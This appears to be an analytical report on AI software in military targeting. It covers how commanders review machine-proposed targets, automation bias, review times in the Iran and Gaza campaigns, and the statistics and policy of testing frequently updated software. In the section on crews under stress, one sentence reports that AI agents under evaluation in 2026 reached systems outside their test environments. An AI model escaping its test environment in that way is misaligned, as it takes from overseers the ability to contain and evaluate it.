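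Conversations are harder to compare than single questions because an operator's second question depends on the first answer. A recorded conversation stops being realistic as soon as the new model replies differently. The trial also can't show whether operators would trust the new model too much, because they haven't seen its answers. A programme could find out by giving the new model to a few operators in an exercise before everyone else receives it.

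If a new model fails in the field, a unit can go back to the earlier one, provided the programme has kept it working with its matching instructions and settings. The Department of War's strategy makes this easier by requiring modular designs that let programmes replace components quickly. Wei and Shu similarly propose converting every model's output to a common format, so that one model can stand in for another. Their paper contains no experiments, and a common format would also make careless replacement easier. A computer in a command post may not have room for two models. Operators may have stopped checking dates by the time the old model returns. Going back also does not correct targets that commanders have already approved.

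The government may also forbid use of the earlier model. The White House's memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but allows waivers of up to a year, including for testing. Such a waiver would help during a replacement, because a programme that must delete the old model before choosing a new one cannot run the two side by side.

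## Human approval of targets proposed by software

The commander who approves a target is often the last person who could prevent a software error from leading to a strike. Whether the commander can do this depends on what the software shows, what the commander can check without it, and how much time the commander has.

### One piece of evidence in three places

Maven Smart System marks potential targets with yellow boxes on live drone or satellite video. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington research centre CSIS, describes how a user selects a target, compares the available weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches its effects. All of this happens on one screen, which drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command in 2024. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said people used to move detections by hand between eight or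 nine systems.

A single screen prevents copying errors but can make it harder to tell whether two pieces of evidence are independent. In the invented mission, suppose the commander sees a truck labelled as a rocket launcher, a launcher symbol on the map and a sentence about a launcher in the summary. If the symbol and the sentence both come from the recognition model's label, the commander has one piece of evidence in three places. For an independent check, the commander could watch the original video, consult another sensor or ask an analyst who has not seen the label.

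A software change can remove such a check without making the label less accurate. If a new release replaces the video with a still image because the network is slow, the commander can no longer see the crane arm swing out. Project Maven faced a similar choice during its first field trials in Somalia. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, told Hendrix in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026) that the team had to choose between a box and a blob to mark a detected person. The blob could hide a weapon on the person's shoulder.

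Other changes remove options before the commander sees any. An essay in War on the Rocks (2026) calls this the triage trap. The merging function in the barn example does this, so training commanders to question recommendations would not help much there.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automation, for example by accepting a machine's recommendation despite contrary evidence. A commander who approves the crane truck as a target because it scored 0.85, although its arm is visible in the video, makes an error of commission. Automation bias also leads to errors of omission, as when an analyst never looks for a launcher because the software raised no alert. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice even when there is evidence that it is more reliable than the alternative.

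Operators' aversion to software can also kill people. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

One review describes earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. This is a problem for anyone who relies on target approval to catch faulty releases. If commanders learn from months of good releases that the software is nearly always right, they will probably be least watchful when a faulty one arrives.

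### Experiments with cadets and Israeli personnel

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Each participant identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Recording the first answer let the researchers measure the advice's effect. The cadets were less prone than the public to misplaced trust and better at judging when to rely on the algorithm.

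The researchers suspect that military education helped but cannot prove it. The two groups also differed in other ways. The cadets all attended one American academy, and fewer than half of those invited took part. They typically finished the survey in 12 minutes, which is too short to show how an officer would treat the two-hundredth target of a shift.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, reports a larger and more realistic test. The researchers built a close replica of a military targeting tool and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, which Schneier (2026) posted in *AI for Military Support*, reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially where a strike risked high collateral damage. One of the researchers wrote for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information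 came from human intelligence officers than from software, and objected that people often assert automation bias in targeting without evidence.

That complaint is fair. War on the Rocks calls automation bias well documented, but it is referring to research on human-machine teams in general, and neither of these military experiments found the wholesale deference that critics fear. But caution in an experiment may not last through months of use. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) about an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first but came round to it, and later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why it had flagged each target. This is one man's experience, but it suggests that the same person can be averse to software at first and trust it too much later.

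In the Israeli experiments, features explaining the AI's advice also reduced aversion to it, which is useful when the advice is good. If explanations also make bad recommendations more convincing, a release that added them could raise the number of bad strikes without changing how the software finds targets. A programme could check for this before release by including known bad targets in the trial.

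### Where the tempo figures come from

Software or an analyst proposes a target, a commander approves it, and a weapon strikes it. The number of targets can differ greatly between these stages. If software proposes 100 trucks in a day, all 100 must be reviewed, even if a commander approves only 30 and guns hit only 25 because five drive away.

The best-known figure from the Iran campaign is the US military's count of more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours. Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026) took it from US military statements and fact sheets available by 1 March, the second day of the war. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, repeated it the next day (transcript in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, 2026).

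Later accounts used the figure of 1,000 targets to measure what AI had produced. War on the Rocks wrote that Central Command used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets in that time. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* wrote of 1,000 targets selected and sorted in the first week, but the Washington Post report it quoted said only that Maven had suggested hundreds. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said AI tools turned hours or days of work into seconds, but he did not name a system or say how many targets any system had produced (DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026)).

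The claim that Maven can process 5,000 targets a day has weaker support. According to GZERO Media, Manson said that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had large language models and 5,000 afterwards. CSIS traces a matching claim, that language models made targeting five times faster, to an anonymous National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency official in Manson's book. War on the Rocks attributes the 5,000 figure to "Project Maven", the name of both the programme and the book. All these accounts give the figure as a measure of what the system can process, but none includes a test or explains what counts as processing a target.

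The United States struck far fewer than 5,000 targets a day. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) lists more than 13,000 targets struck by 6 April, the 38th day of the campaign, an average of about 342 a day.

At the African Lion exercise, Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero told CBS News that a single decision took three minutes instead of two or three hours. That would be 40 to 60 times faster, but the longer time is his estimate of how an earlier unit would have performed, and nobody ran the drill both ways. A person approved the target and ordered the artillery to fire. CBS News does not report how much of the three minutes that person spent looking at the evidence.

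### Minutes per target

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If 20 approvers were on duty at all times and shared the targets equally, each would have about 29 minutes per target. At 5,000 targets a day, each would have about six minutes. Twenty is an assumption, but it is about the size of the entire targeting cell that the 18th Airborne Corps used with Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024.

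Keeping 20 people on duty around the clock takes 60 people working eight-hour shifts. If there were only 20 in total, the time available for each target would fall by two thirds. The table also includes a goal of 1,000 "high-quality" targeting decisions an hour, which intelligence officials have set for Maven, according to War on the Rocks.

| Pace | Targets a day | One target every | Time each, 20 on duty at all times | Time each, 20 people in three shifts |
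|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign average | 342 | 4 min 13 s | 84 min | 28 min |
| First day in Iran | 1,000 | 86 s | 29 min | 10 min |
| Claimed capacity | 5,000 | 17 s | 6 min | 2 min |
| Officials' goal | 24,000 | 3.6 s | 72 s | 24 s |

These times assume that approvers do nothing else, examine only targets that forces go on to strike, and start each one from scratch on the day. If they rejected as many proposals as they approved, the 29 minutes would fall to about 14. If two people also had to examine every target, the time would halve again, to about 7 minutes.

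Earlier preparation has the opposite effect. Caine said the first strikes resulted from months, and in some cases years, of planning against these targets. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) outlines how such planning works. An intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets, specialists match them to munitions, a lawyer advises the commander, and planners then turn the database into a war plan.

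Suppose commanders had approved 800 of the first day's 1,000 targets in advance, and each needed only a two-minute check for recent changes. Twenty approvers on duty around the clock have 28,800 minutes a day between them. The checks would take 1,600, leaving 136 minutes for each of the 200 new targets. That is ample time if two minutes is enough to discover that an old target has changed, but the wrong database record for the school in Minab shows that this is not a safe assumption.

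Central Command has not published the number of approvers or the share of targets approved beforehand, so the first day's count could reflect careful review of each target or hardly any review. But at the higher rate of 24,000 targets a day, even 20 people on duty around the clock could not watch two minutes of video for each target.

### How many AI plans worked, and who judged them

The US Air Force has tested software for the step after a target appears, when staff plan how to respond. In its DASH experiments, AI tools and military personnel produce courses of action, which are outline plans that cover matters such as which aircraft to send and by what route.

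During DASH-2 in 2025, AI tools generated attack plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but some of the plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude told Breaking Defense (2025) that people would have to check that plans were viable "for the foreseeable future". The U.S. Air Force's official release, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, gave a more favorable account, reporting that the software was about as accurate as people. It also reported that, in one case, adjusting a single algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

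That adjustment is a software change, and it would cut the number of bad recommendations the commander has to catch from 30 in every 100 to fewer than ten. A change in the other direction would triple the number, and the commander's screen could look the same in either case.

Plans are harder to check when software produces so many. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 plans for solving about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. No commander can read 300 plans for one problem, so software has to rank them, and a faulty ranking could hide the best plan even if every plan near the top was valid.

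The Air Force's DASH-3 experiment gave better results in September 2025. Tools from six companies competed with personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain. Of the best tool's plans, 97% were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of the human teams' plans. The human teams typically took about 19 minutes to produce a plan. The Air Force also judged the plans itself, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026).

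Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, acknowledged that the problems were deliberately outside the participants' normal training and that participants worked under stress with about 20 pages of unfamiliar briefing material. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the data and rewritten the narrative parts so that its software could use them. Comparing the best of six tools with people's typical performance also favours the software. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

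The experiment is still good evidence that software can plan well from clean data and that tired people with too much to read make many mistakes. It did not test how well people review the software's plans. The Air Force could test that by giving officers the best tool's plans, including the invalid 3%, and recording how many of the invalid ones they reject.

### Twenty seconds in Gaza, ninety in an Australian scenario

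The best-known dispute over review times concerns Israel's use of AI in Gaza. Israel's Lavender system gives a percentage score for how likely a Palestinian is to belong to a militant group. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, and the claim that personnel approved Lavender's recommendations after about 20 seconds became widely known. An essay on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site, covers the dispute. The Israel Defense Forces called the published figures "baseless in fact" and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence to aid human analysis.

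Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. The NZ Herald reported that an intelligence analyst vets recommendations from Israel's targeting software before a senior officer adds them to a bank of targets. Some accounts may describe different steps, since a 20-second check could follow hours of analysis or replace it. Without logs of individual decisions, outsiders cannot tell which happened.

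The accepted level of confidence also affects review time. Lowering it, like lowering the display threshold in the invented mission, gives reviewers more targets to examine, and the added targets are more doubtful on average. Changing this setting could weaken review as much as an order to hurry.

According to The Cove's essay, the need for a clear procedure is the same whether reviewers had 20 seconds or 200. That is true, but a reviewer with 20 seconds can do little more than read the card, while 200 seconds is enough to watch a piece of video and call an analyst.

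In the essay's scenario, an Australian commander has 90 seconds to decide whether to approve a target that a partner country's model has proposed with a confidence of 0.94. The Australian legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The commander is responsible under Australian law but did not build or review the software and cannot fully audit it. The strike goes well, but only because the commander happens to improvise a sound procedure.

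The essay offers five draft procedures for units to try. In the first, the operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's identifier and the origin of its data, and the commander acknowledges each aloud. In the second, staff flag a target if the model that proposed it was recently updated. The third requires a second person to authorize riskier strikes. In the fourth, the legal officer asks whether the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI". In the fifth, a later review records the model and its confidence score.

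The flag for recent updates is the most original of these procedures, because the commander learns of a software change while approving a target. Reading out the score is less useful by itself. Suppose 94 of every 100 targets scored at 0.94 were genuine under the old model, but only 80 are under the new one. The commander would still hear and acknowledge 0.94. If vendors updated their models every few weeks, nearly every target would carry the flag, and commanders would soon stop noticing it. A short note about what had changed would work better. The essay proposes the procedures for trial and reports no results from using them.

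### What US policy requires of human judgment

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued on 25 January 2023. It requires developers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Officials often promise a human in the loop, but as Manson told Hendrix, the directive's wording is different and could mean something closer to supervision.

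The standard is deliberately flexible because defending a ship under missile attack requires a different amount of human involvement from studying a bunker for a month. But it does not specify a minimum time, a number of sources or what the approver must be able to see. The British standard, "appropriate human oversight", and the one in NATO's principles, "appropriate levels of judgment and care", are no more specific. The US rule also concerns the design of weapon systems. Maven proposes targets for weapons that other people fire, so it is debatable how far the rule covers a change to its screens.

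The human role had already moved towards supervision when Manson did her reporting in 2023 and 2024. Maven's developers counted six points in their decision cycle that involved a person. Manson said that with Maven, computers were replacing people at three of those points, and the person was becoming a supervisor at another. A commander still made the final decision to strike. In April 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that AI would not make lethal battlefield decisions, but according to CBS News he did not answer directly when senators asked whether that would always be true.

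### More time for judgment or more targets

Supporters of software that proposes targets argue that it gives people more time to think. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said in an interview that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Critics reply that people cannot properly question recommendations that arrive so fast. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, published by the Canadian research centre CIGI, warns that human judgment may become a procedural step.

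Cukor's figures show how both could be right. If a target takes an hour, analysts spend about 58 minutes gathering data and two minutes thinking about it. Suppose software cuts the gathering to six minutes. A team could then handle the same number of targets and think about each for 54 minutes, or keep to two minutes of thought and handle more than seven times as many. Which it did would depend on how many targets the commander demanded.

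The Iran campaign suggests that much of the time saved was used to process more targets. CSIS describes the first day's 1,000 targets as ten times what was possible before Maven. Planners may still have given each target more thought, because they had prepared for months and may have had a large staff. CSIS also claims that Maven speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor", but its article offers no evidence about how people reviewed those targets, which is needed to support the claim. The experiments with cadets and Israeli personnel suggest that people with military training can resist bad advice, but do not show that they still do so when a commander wants 1,000 targets overnight.

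Manson thinks the military would need to disclose how long it spends on each decision and how many sources it uses to corroborate each target. The military may already have much of this information, since people familiar with Maven told her that the system tags every piece of data and lets investigators trace it.

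## Operational testing of software that keeps changing

Commanders who approve targets need to know how often their software gets a target wrong. Testers can find out before a war by having a real crew use the software in realistic conditions and counting the errors. But the result describes only the release that the crew used. If the programme replaces it a week later, the new release may behave differently, so the commander can no longer rely on the test result.

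### Developmental and operational tests

*Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), distinguishes developmental from operational testing. Contractors and government staff both do developmental testing, which gives engineers feedback on a design. The government conducts operational testing to establish whether a system is effective and suitable in realistic conditions before full production or deployment.

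In the barn example, an engineer doing a developmental test would feed the merging function two reports from 80 metres apart and check that it returned two trucks. This takes seconds, and a failure identifies the faulty function. In an operational test, a division's own strike cell might work through a night of drone video, poor radio links and changing orders while evaluators counted how many aim points were on the right truck. That takes far longer, but it could reveal that analysts stop opening the video when targets arrive quickly, which no test of the function would show.

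The law bars manufacturers from taking part in operational tests so that they cannot influence the outcome, according to POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*. An engineer could influence a test unintentionally. If a data feed freezes and the engineer restarts the server within a minute, the evaluators record no problem, even though a unit without that engineer would have lost the feed. The rule is hard to apply to software that company engineers maintain from inside the command post. If a unit will fight with those engineers beside it, testing without them is less realistic, but if they take part, the evaluators need to record every time they step in.

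Independence also matters because the people responsible for a system have reasons to avoid its hardest test. POGO, an advocacy group, recounts how Air Force colonel James Burton struggled for years to make the Army fire live antitank weapons at a Bradley fighting vehicle carrying its normal fuel and ammunition. Congress had created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after embarrassments with weapons including an air defence gun and the M16 rifle, which jammed in combat.

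### Three hundred trials and ten releases

Suppose evaluators run a release through realistic missions and count a mission as failed if any target appears in the wrong place, carries the wrong label or never appears. If missions are independent and the release fails in 10% of them, the chance of one mission without a failure is 0.9, and the chance of two is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. With a failure rate of p, the chance of n missions without a failure is (1 − p)^n.

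Evaluators who have seen n missions without a failure can calculate the highest failure rate, p, that is still plausible. The usual cut-off is a 5% chance of seeing no failures, so they solve (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The solution is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and it is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

To show a failure rate below 1%, evaluators need 299 missions without a failure. If one mission fails, they need 473 in total. At the Iran campaign's average of 342 targets a day, a 1% failure rate would still leave analysts and commanders three or four wrong targets to catch every day.

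Suppose a programme can run only 300 test missions and issues ten releases during them, so each release gets 30. If no mission fails, the upper bound on the failure rate of each release, judged on its own 30 missions, is about 9.5%, or 32 wrong targets a day. The table gives the chance that a faulty release would pass testing without a failure.

| Missions that the release gets wrong | Chance of passing 30 trials | Chance of passing 299 trials |
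|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 5% |
| 2% | 55% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 21% | Below 0.1% |
| 10% | 4% | Below 0.1% |

The 300 missions do support the claim that the ten releases' average failure rate is below 1%. But the average would also be below 1% if nine releases never failed and the tenth failed in 9.5% of missions, and a unit using the tenth would not benefit from the reliability of the other nine.

Running 299 missions of 20 minutes each would occupy a crew for about 100 hours, and a programme with weekly releases would have to repeat them every week. Automated tests can replay thousands of recorded missions overnight without a crew, but the formula assumes that the trials are independent. If a programme replays the same 30 recordings ten times and the software responds identically each time, it still has only 30 trials, and the bound remains 9.5%.

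The bound also applies only to the mix of missions in the test. Suppose crane trucks appear in 1% of missions and a release mistakes half of them for rocket launchers. That release would still have a 22% chance of passing 300 trials without a failure. Evaluators can test crane trucks separately, and 59 trials without a failure would be enough to show an error rate below 5%. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) recommends this kind of planning, known as design of experiments, to get the most information from scarce tests and to combine data from several events.

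### Carrying evidence to the next release

Evaluators don't have to start again with each release if they can show that the new release would have behaved the same way in the earlier missions. They can first use hashes and version records to establish which components are unchanged. The programme then runs regression tests, which repeat earlier inputs on the new release and compare the outputs with the old ones. It also needs to justify a limit on what the change could affect, because regression tests can't cover everything.

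The correction to the merging function is a good candidate for reusing earlier test results. The faulty version merged reports within 100 metres of each other, so in missions where no two reports were that close, neither the old nor the new version should merge anything. If 240 of the 300 earlier missions met this condition, their results can carry over. Evaluators would then have to run 60 new missions with reports close together, and if there were no failures in those 60, they could again claim a failure rate below 1%.

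The argument fails if the change has effects outside the function. If the correction puts more trucks on the screen, analysts have less time for each one, including in missions that follow a busy 15 minutes. Software components can also share a clock or memory, so a small error in one can disrupt another, as in the Patriot battery. When an AI model is replaced, usually no such argument can be made.

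Small allowances also add up. Suppose engineers show that each release can alter the outcome of at most 0.5% of missions, and evaluators therefore keep relying on the original 300 trials. After ten releases, up to 5% of missions could have different outcomes. If all of those were failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would have risen from 1% to about 6%, even though every release stayed within its limit. A programme should therefore compare each release with the last version that a crew fully tested, as well as with the previous release.

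### The testing rules in Instruction 8430.01

The Department of War's Instruction 8430.01 ties testing to the delivery pipeline to help testing keep up with software changes. Under paragraph 2.7.d, the Director must require testers to plan early, observe development and conduct operational evaluations integrated with the pipeline. Testers must also accept validated automated test results, security scans, performance data and data from systems in use as "test evidence of sufficient operational fidelity". Paragraph 2.8.h places the same duties on the military services and other components.

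Replaying missions in the pipeline is a sensible answer to the shortage of trials. If the pipeline replays 3,000 varied missions for every release, evaluators can spend their few days with a crew on questions they cannot answer by replay. They also learn about a fault while the developer still remembers writing the code.

But the instruction's wording on fidelity is ambiguous. It most naturally means that testers must accept automated results if they are realistic enough, although a programme manager under schedule pressure could read it as an order to treat validated results as realistic enough. The instruction does not define sufficient fidelity or specify who judges it. A replay of clear drone video from a training range might reproduce the software's inputs exactly and still be a poor guide to how the software would perform at a front where smoke and jamming spoil half the pictures.

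Paragraph 3.5.d merges developmental and operational testing into a "seamless continuum" and places a testing function inside each development effort. One event can then supply data for both kinds of testing, as long as evaluators assess the data separately for each. This saves a great deal of time and need not compromise anyone's judgment. However, working in the same office to the same deadline may compromise it, especially if the same team chooses the missions. Programmes outside the Director's oversight depend heavily on the services' own test organisations.

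The paragraph also requires programmes to hold periodic, independent government cyber tests, because automation supplies only part of the evidence. Government testers look for ways to attack the software and check the automated findings. The instruction classes these tests as developmental and sets no frequency for them. It has no similar requirement for a periodic, independent test of whether the software puts targets in the right place. Other Pentagon manuals that the instruction cites govern operational testing, and a programme can do more than the minimum.

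### GAO's 13 recommendations

Software in a kill chain often belongs to a larger weapon programme whose testing follows older rules. GAO compared the Pentagon's test policies with practices at leading companies. Those companies involve testers early, test in repeated cycles, use digital models of the product and keep asking users for feedback. The Pentagon's policies for software and urgent purchases included some of these practices. Its policies for major programmes and for the faster "middle tier" programmes, which together account for most spending on weapons, largely omitted them, as did the key documents of the programmes GAO reviewed.

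GAO made 13 recommendations for putting these practices into policy. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one, and GAO stands by them all. The auditors reviewed written policy more than practice, and they finished before Instruction 8430.01 appeared. That instruction partly does what they wanted for software by calling for early planning, repeated testing and regular contact with users.

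In the report, GAO also compares testing to a canary in a coal mine because it exposes existing problems, though programmes often cite those problems as the reason for their delays. In GAO's account, many programmes begin with unrealistic plans, and tests reveal this late. GAO also thinks that the traditional approach of testing at the end does little to speed up delivery.

### Crews under stress

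Automated tests provide the weakest evidence about how people will respond to the software's output. Suppose the corrected merging function shows one moving truck as two. A replay would record the extra symbol on the map, but not what an analyst would do about it. A rested analyst might notice that both symbols come from the same vehicle and delete one. After ten hours of work, with someone on the radio asking for the next target, the same analyst might see the same output and pass both symbols to the guns.

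Data from systems in use can help a little. It might show that the analyst looked at the second symbol for four seconds, but not whether the analyst recognised the truck at once or was too tired to look properly. DOT&E's annual report predicts that vast software systems and extensive use of AI will make it more important to measure operators' workload, fatigue and frustration, and notes that surveys are often the only way to do so.

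Surveys can reveal that analysts are exhausted, but they may miss excessive trust in the software, because analysts who trust it too much may report only that they like it. Instruction 8430.01 requires programmes to collect user satisfaction and usage data, but both could rise as people stopped checking the software's output. Evaluators need to compare what operators did with what was on the ground, so they must either place the vehicles themselves or know exactly where they were.

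A programme would not have the resources to run such a test every week. It could run the automated tests on every release and test with a crew at fixed intervals and whenever a release changed what the crew saw, how many targets they received or which model they relied on. AI agents under evaluation in 2026 reached systems outside their test environments, so a live evaluation of an agent also needs controls to keep the agent inside the test environment.

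### The Director's findings for fiscal 2025

DOT&E's annual report covers the year to 30 September 2025, when the office oversaw 173 systems. It found the testing adequate for 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate for six and inadequate for four, roughly in line with the previous nine years. The causes of inadequate testing included early fielding without any operational test and differences between the systems tested and the systems delivered to units.

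The office recommends testing the hardware and software that units will receive. This is good advice for a missile, but with weekly software releases, the tested version would be about four releases behind by the end of a month-long test. A programme can therefore follow the advice only if it freezes a version or shows which results still apply to later releases.

| Question | Systems judged | Found fully satisfactory in fiscal 2025 | Previous nine years |
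|---|---|---|---|
| Effective in its missions | 11 | 4 (36%) | 53% |
| Suitable, including reliability and training | 13 | 3 (23%) | 48% |
| Survivable | 12 | 6 (50%) | 30% |

These numbers are small, and the office evaluates different systems each year. If the true rate of effective systems were still 53%, chance alone would produce four or fewer out of 11 in about one year in five. The lack of data is more telling. In ten of the office's 28 evaluation reports, early fielding and early tests had not produced enough data for a full assessment. Immature software comes first in the report's examples of common problems, followed by poor reliability and unreliable networks.

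On AI, the report mostly describes what testers still lack. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, its chapter on staff and facilities, says measuring the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems requires expertise in software integration and data analysis. It also calls for simulated ranges where testers can try autonomous systems under realistic conditions. The office completed a separate report, for a Senate committee, on testing whether AI systems can survive attack.

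The annual report has an entry for the Army's Command Post Computing Environment, but none under the name Maven Smart System or NGC2. The office may still have overseen both, since it oversees many more systems than it describes in separate entries, but the public has no independent evaluation of either in the report where it would normally look for one.

### Cuts to the Director's office

The office lost much of its staff during the year that the report covers. *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), a Department of Defense memorandum that Pete Hegseth signed on 27 May, limited it to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. It previously employed 94 people, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). That is a cut of about 52%, so the reported figure of more than half is correct.

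The department has since restored some of the civilian posts. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review of the reorganisation, gives the authorized numbers.

| Authorized civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| All other posts | 60 | 21 | 31 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The cyber group is almost back to its old size, but the land group, which presumably handles most Army systems, has recovered one of the 15 posts it lost. Instruction 8430.01 follows the same pattern. It protects independent testing of security better than independent testing of whether a system does its job on the battlefield.

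According to Hegseth's memorandum, the department made the cuts because an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that the law did not require and that was affecting the department's ability to deploy the best systems quickly. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. That is over $6 million for each of the 49 people who left the headcount, so most of the saving must come from elsewhere. The memorandum also ended the office's contractor support within seven days, though the office could ask for some of it back after 60 days.

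The memorandum names no redundant function and no system that the office delayed, although an organisation with so many layers of testing certainly duplicates some work. It left the office's legal duties in place. DOT&E plans to study how recent cuts have affected the expertise of the department's test workforce, but it would have been more useful to assess the likely effects before making the cuts.

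The list of programmes under oversight shrank too. POGO counted 251 programmes marked for operational testing in May 2025 and 152 in early August. GAO's counts are higher, at 265 in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025, because they also include programmes that the office oversees only for live-fire testing.

Some of the fall reflects changes in how programs are recorded. The office says it merged some entries and kept others under live-fire oversight alone, and GAO found that several factors contributed. Other changes removed real scrutiny. The Army's new XM7 rifle, for example, lost its operational oversight, although POGO quotes an earlier finding by the office that the rifle and its sight had a low probability of completing a 72-hour wartime mission without a critical failure.

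Each person has more programmes to oversee, even though the list is shorter. The office had about three programmes for every authorized civilian post before the cut and nearly six at the end of September 2025. If the list has stayed the same length, the posts restored by January would lower the ratio to just under four. Many of these programmes are now updated far more often than a tank or a ship. War on the Rocks argues that the office has not adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months, and the office's own list of missing skills partly supports this.

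GAO also asks whether Congress needs an explicit rule to keep the office involved with middle-tier and other programmes that are not legally major defence acquisitions. This matters for command software, which can affect thousands of strikes while costing much less than a fighter aircraft.

### The July 2026 demonstration deadline

While the testing office shrank, the Pentagon put more weight on demonstrations and field use. The Department of War's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 set up seven "pace-setting projects", including Agent Network, which applies AI agents to battle management and kill chains, and Swarm Forge, which develops ways to use AI-enabled systems in combat. The military organisations due to take over the projects had to demonstrate each one by 9 July.

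War on the Rocks states that the department missed this deadline and has made no statement about the projects' status. This claim comes from a single commentary, which does not name the late projects. At least one project had an event planned in time, as *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* (Jamison, 2026) reported that companies and military operators would hold a Swarm Forge demonstration in Florida from 22 to 26 June. However, the department did announce Agent Network on 25 June, according to *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026).

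The deadline applied to all seven projects, so War on the Rocks would be right if even one demonstration was missing. The Agent Network announcement, two weeks before the deadline, described a launch with testing and operational evaluation still to come. The claim is therefore plausible but unconfirmed, and even if it is true, the department may have demonstrated some of the projects.

Meeting the deadline would in any case have proved little about reliability, because a team can rehearse a demonstration, choose a release that works and stop when it succeeds. Evaluators fix the number of trials and the definition of failure in advance. The strategy's measures of progress have a similar weakness. They include deployment speed, and future funding is to depend mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects the mission. A unit could use a tool heavily because it was accurate or because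 nobody had time to work without it.

Officials also cite combat as proof that the software works. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, wrote in May testimony to the House Armed Services Committee that the Iran campaign was proving the power of AI-enabled warfare, and that the question was no longer "whether it works" but how to extend it to more than three million users. Combat does expose software to conditions that no test range can reproduce. But the count of targets struck has no matching count of targets that the software missed or misplaced, and the software may have changed several times during the 38-day campaign. To use the campaign as test evidence, independent evaluators would need the software's logs and release numbers, and a reliable account of what stood at each aim point.

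## The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control in field exercises, 2025–2026

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the US Army's replacement for the separate systems that its units use to manage artillery, supplies and airspace. The Army developed the prototype during exercises from September 2025 to July 2026, and companies changed the software while soldiers were using it. Reporters obtained an internal security memo early in that period, so the public can see what reviewers found at one approval gate and part of what happened next.

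### Four layers and more than 60 companies

GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), an audit of the programme's schedule and costs, describes NGC2 as a stack of four layers. A different Army programme manager is responsible for each one.

| Layer | What it does | Funds requested for fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | Moves data by radio and satellite | $1,742 million |
| Infrastructure | Stores and processes data, in the cloud and in the field | $1,211 million |
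| Data | Gives every application a common source of data | $140 million |
| Application | Provides the maps and tools that soldiers use | $215 million |

The data and application layers account for only about 11% of the money, but most of the faults in the invented artillery mission would arise in them. The merging function, the display threshold and the no-strike list feed would each belong to one of the two.

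In July 2025 the Army chose Anduril, a defence technology company, to build a prototype of the whole NGC2 stack for the 4th Infantry Division in Colorado. Terrill reported for Military Times that the prototype cost $99.6 million. Anduril's partners included Palantir and Microsoft. Lockheed Martin won a separate agreement to build a data layer for the 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii. A year later, NGC2 combined more than 40 applications from over 60 companies, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*.

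The Army rated both prototypes as low technical risk. It regarded Anduril's, for example, as a larger version of the company's earlier work.

### The memo of 5 September 2025

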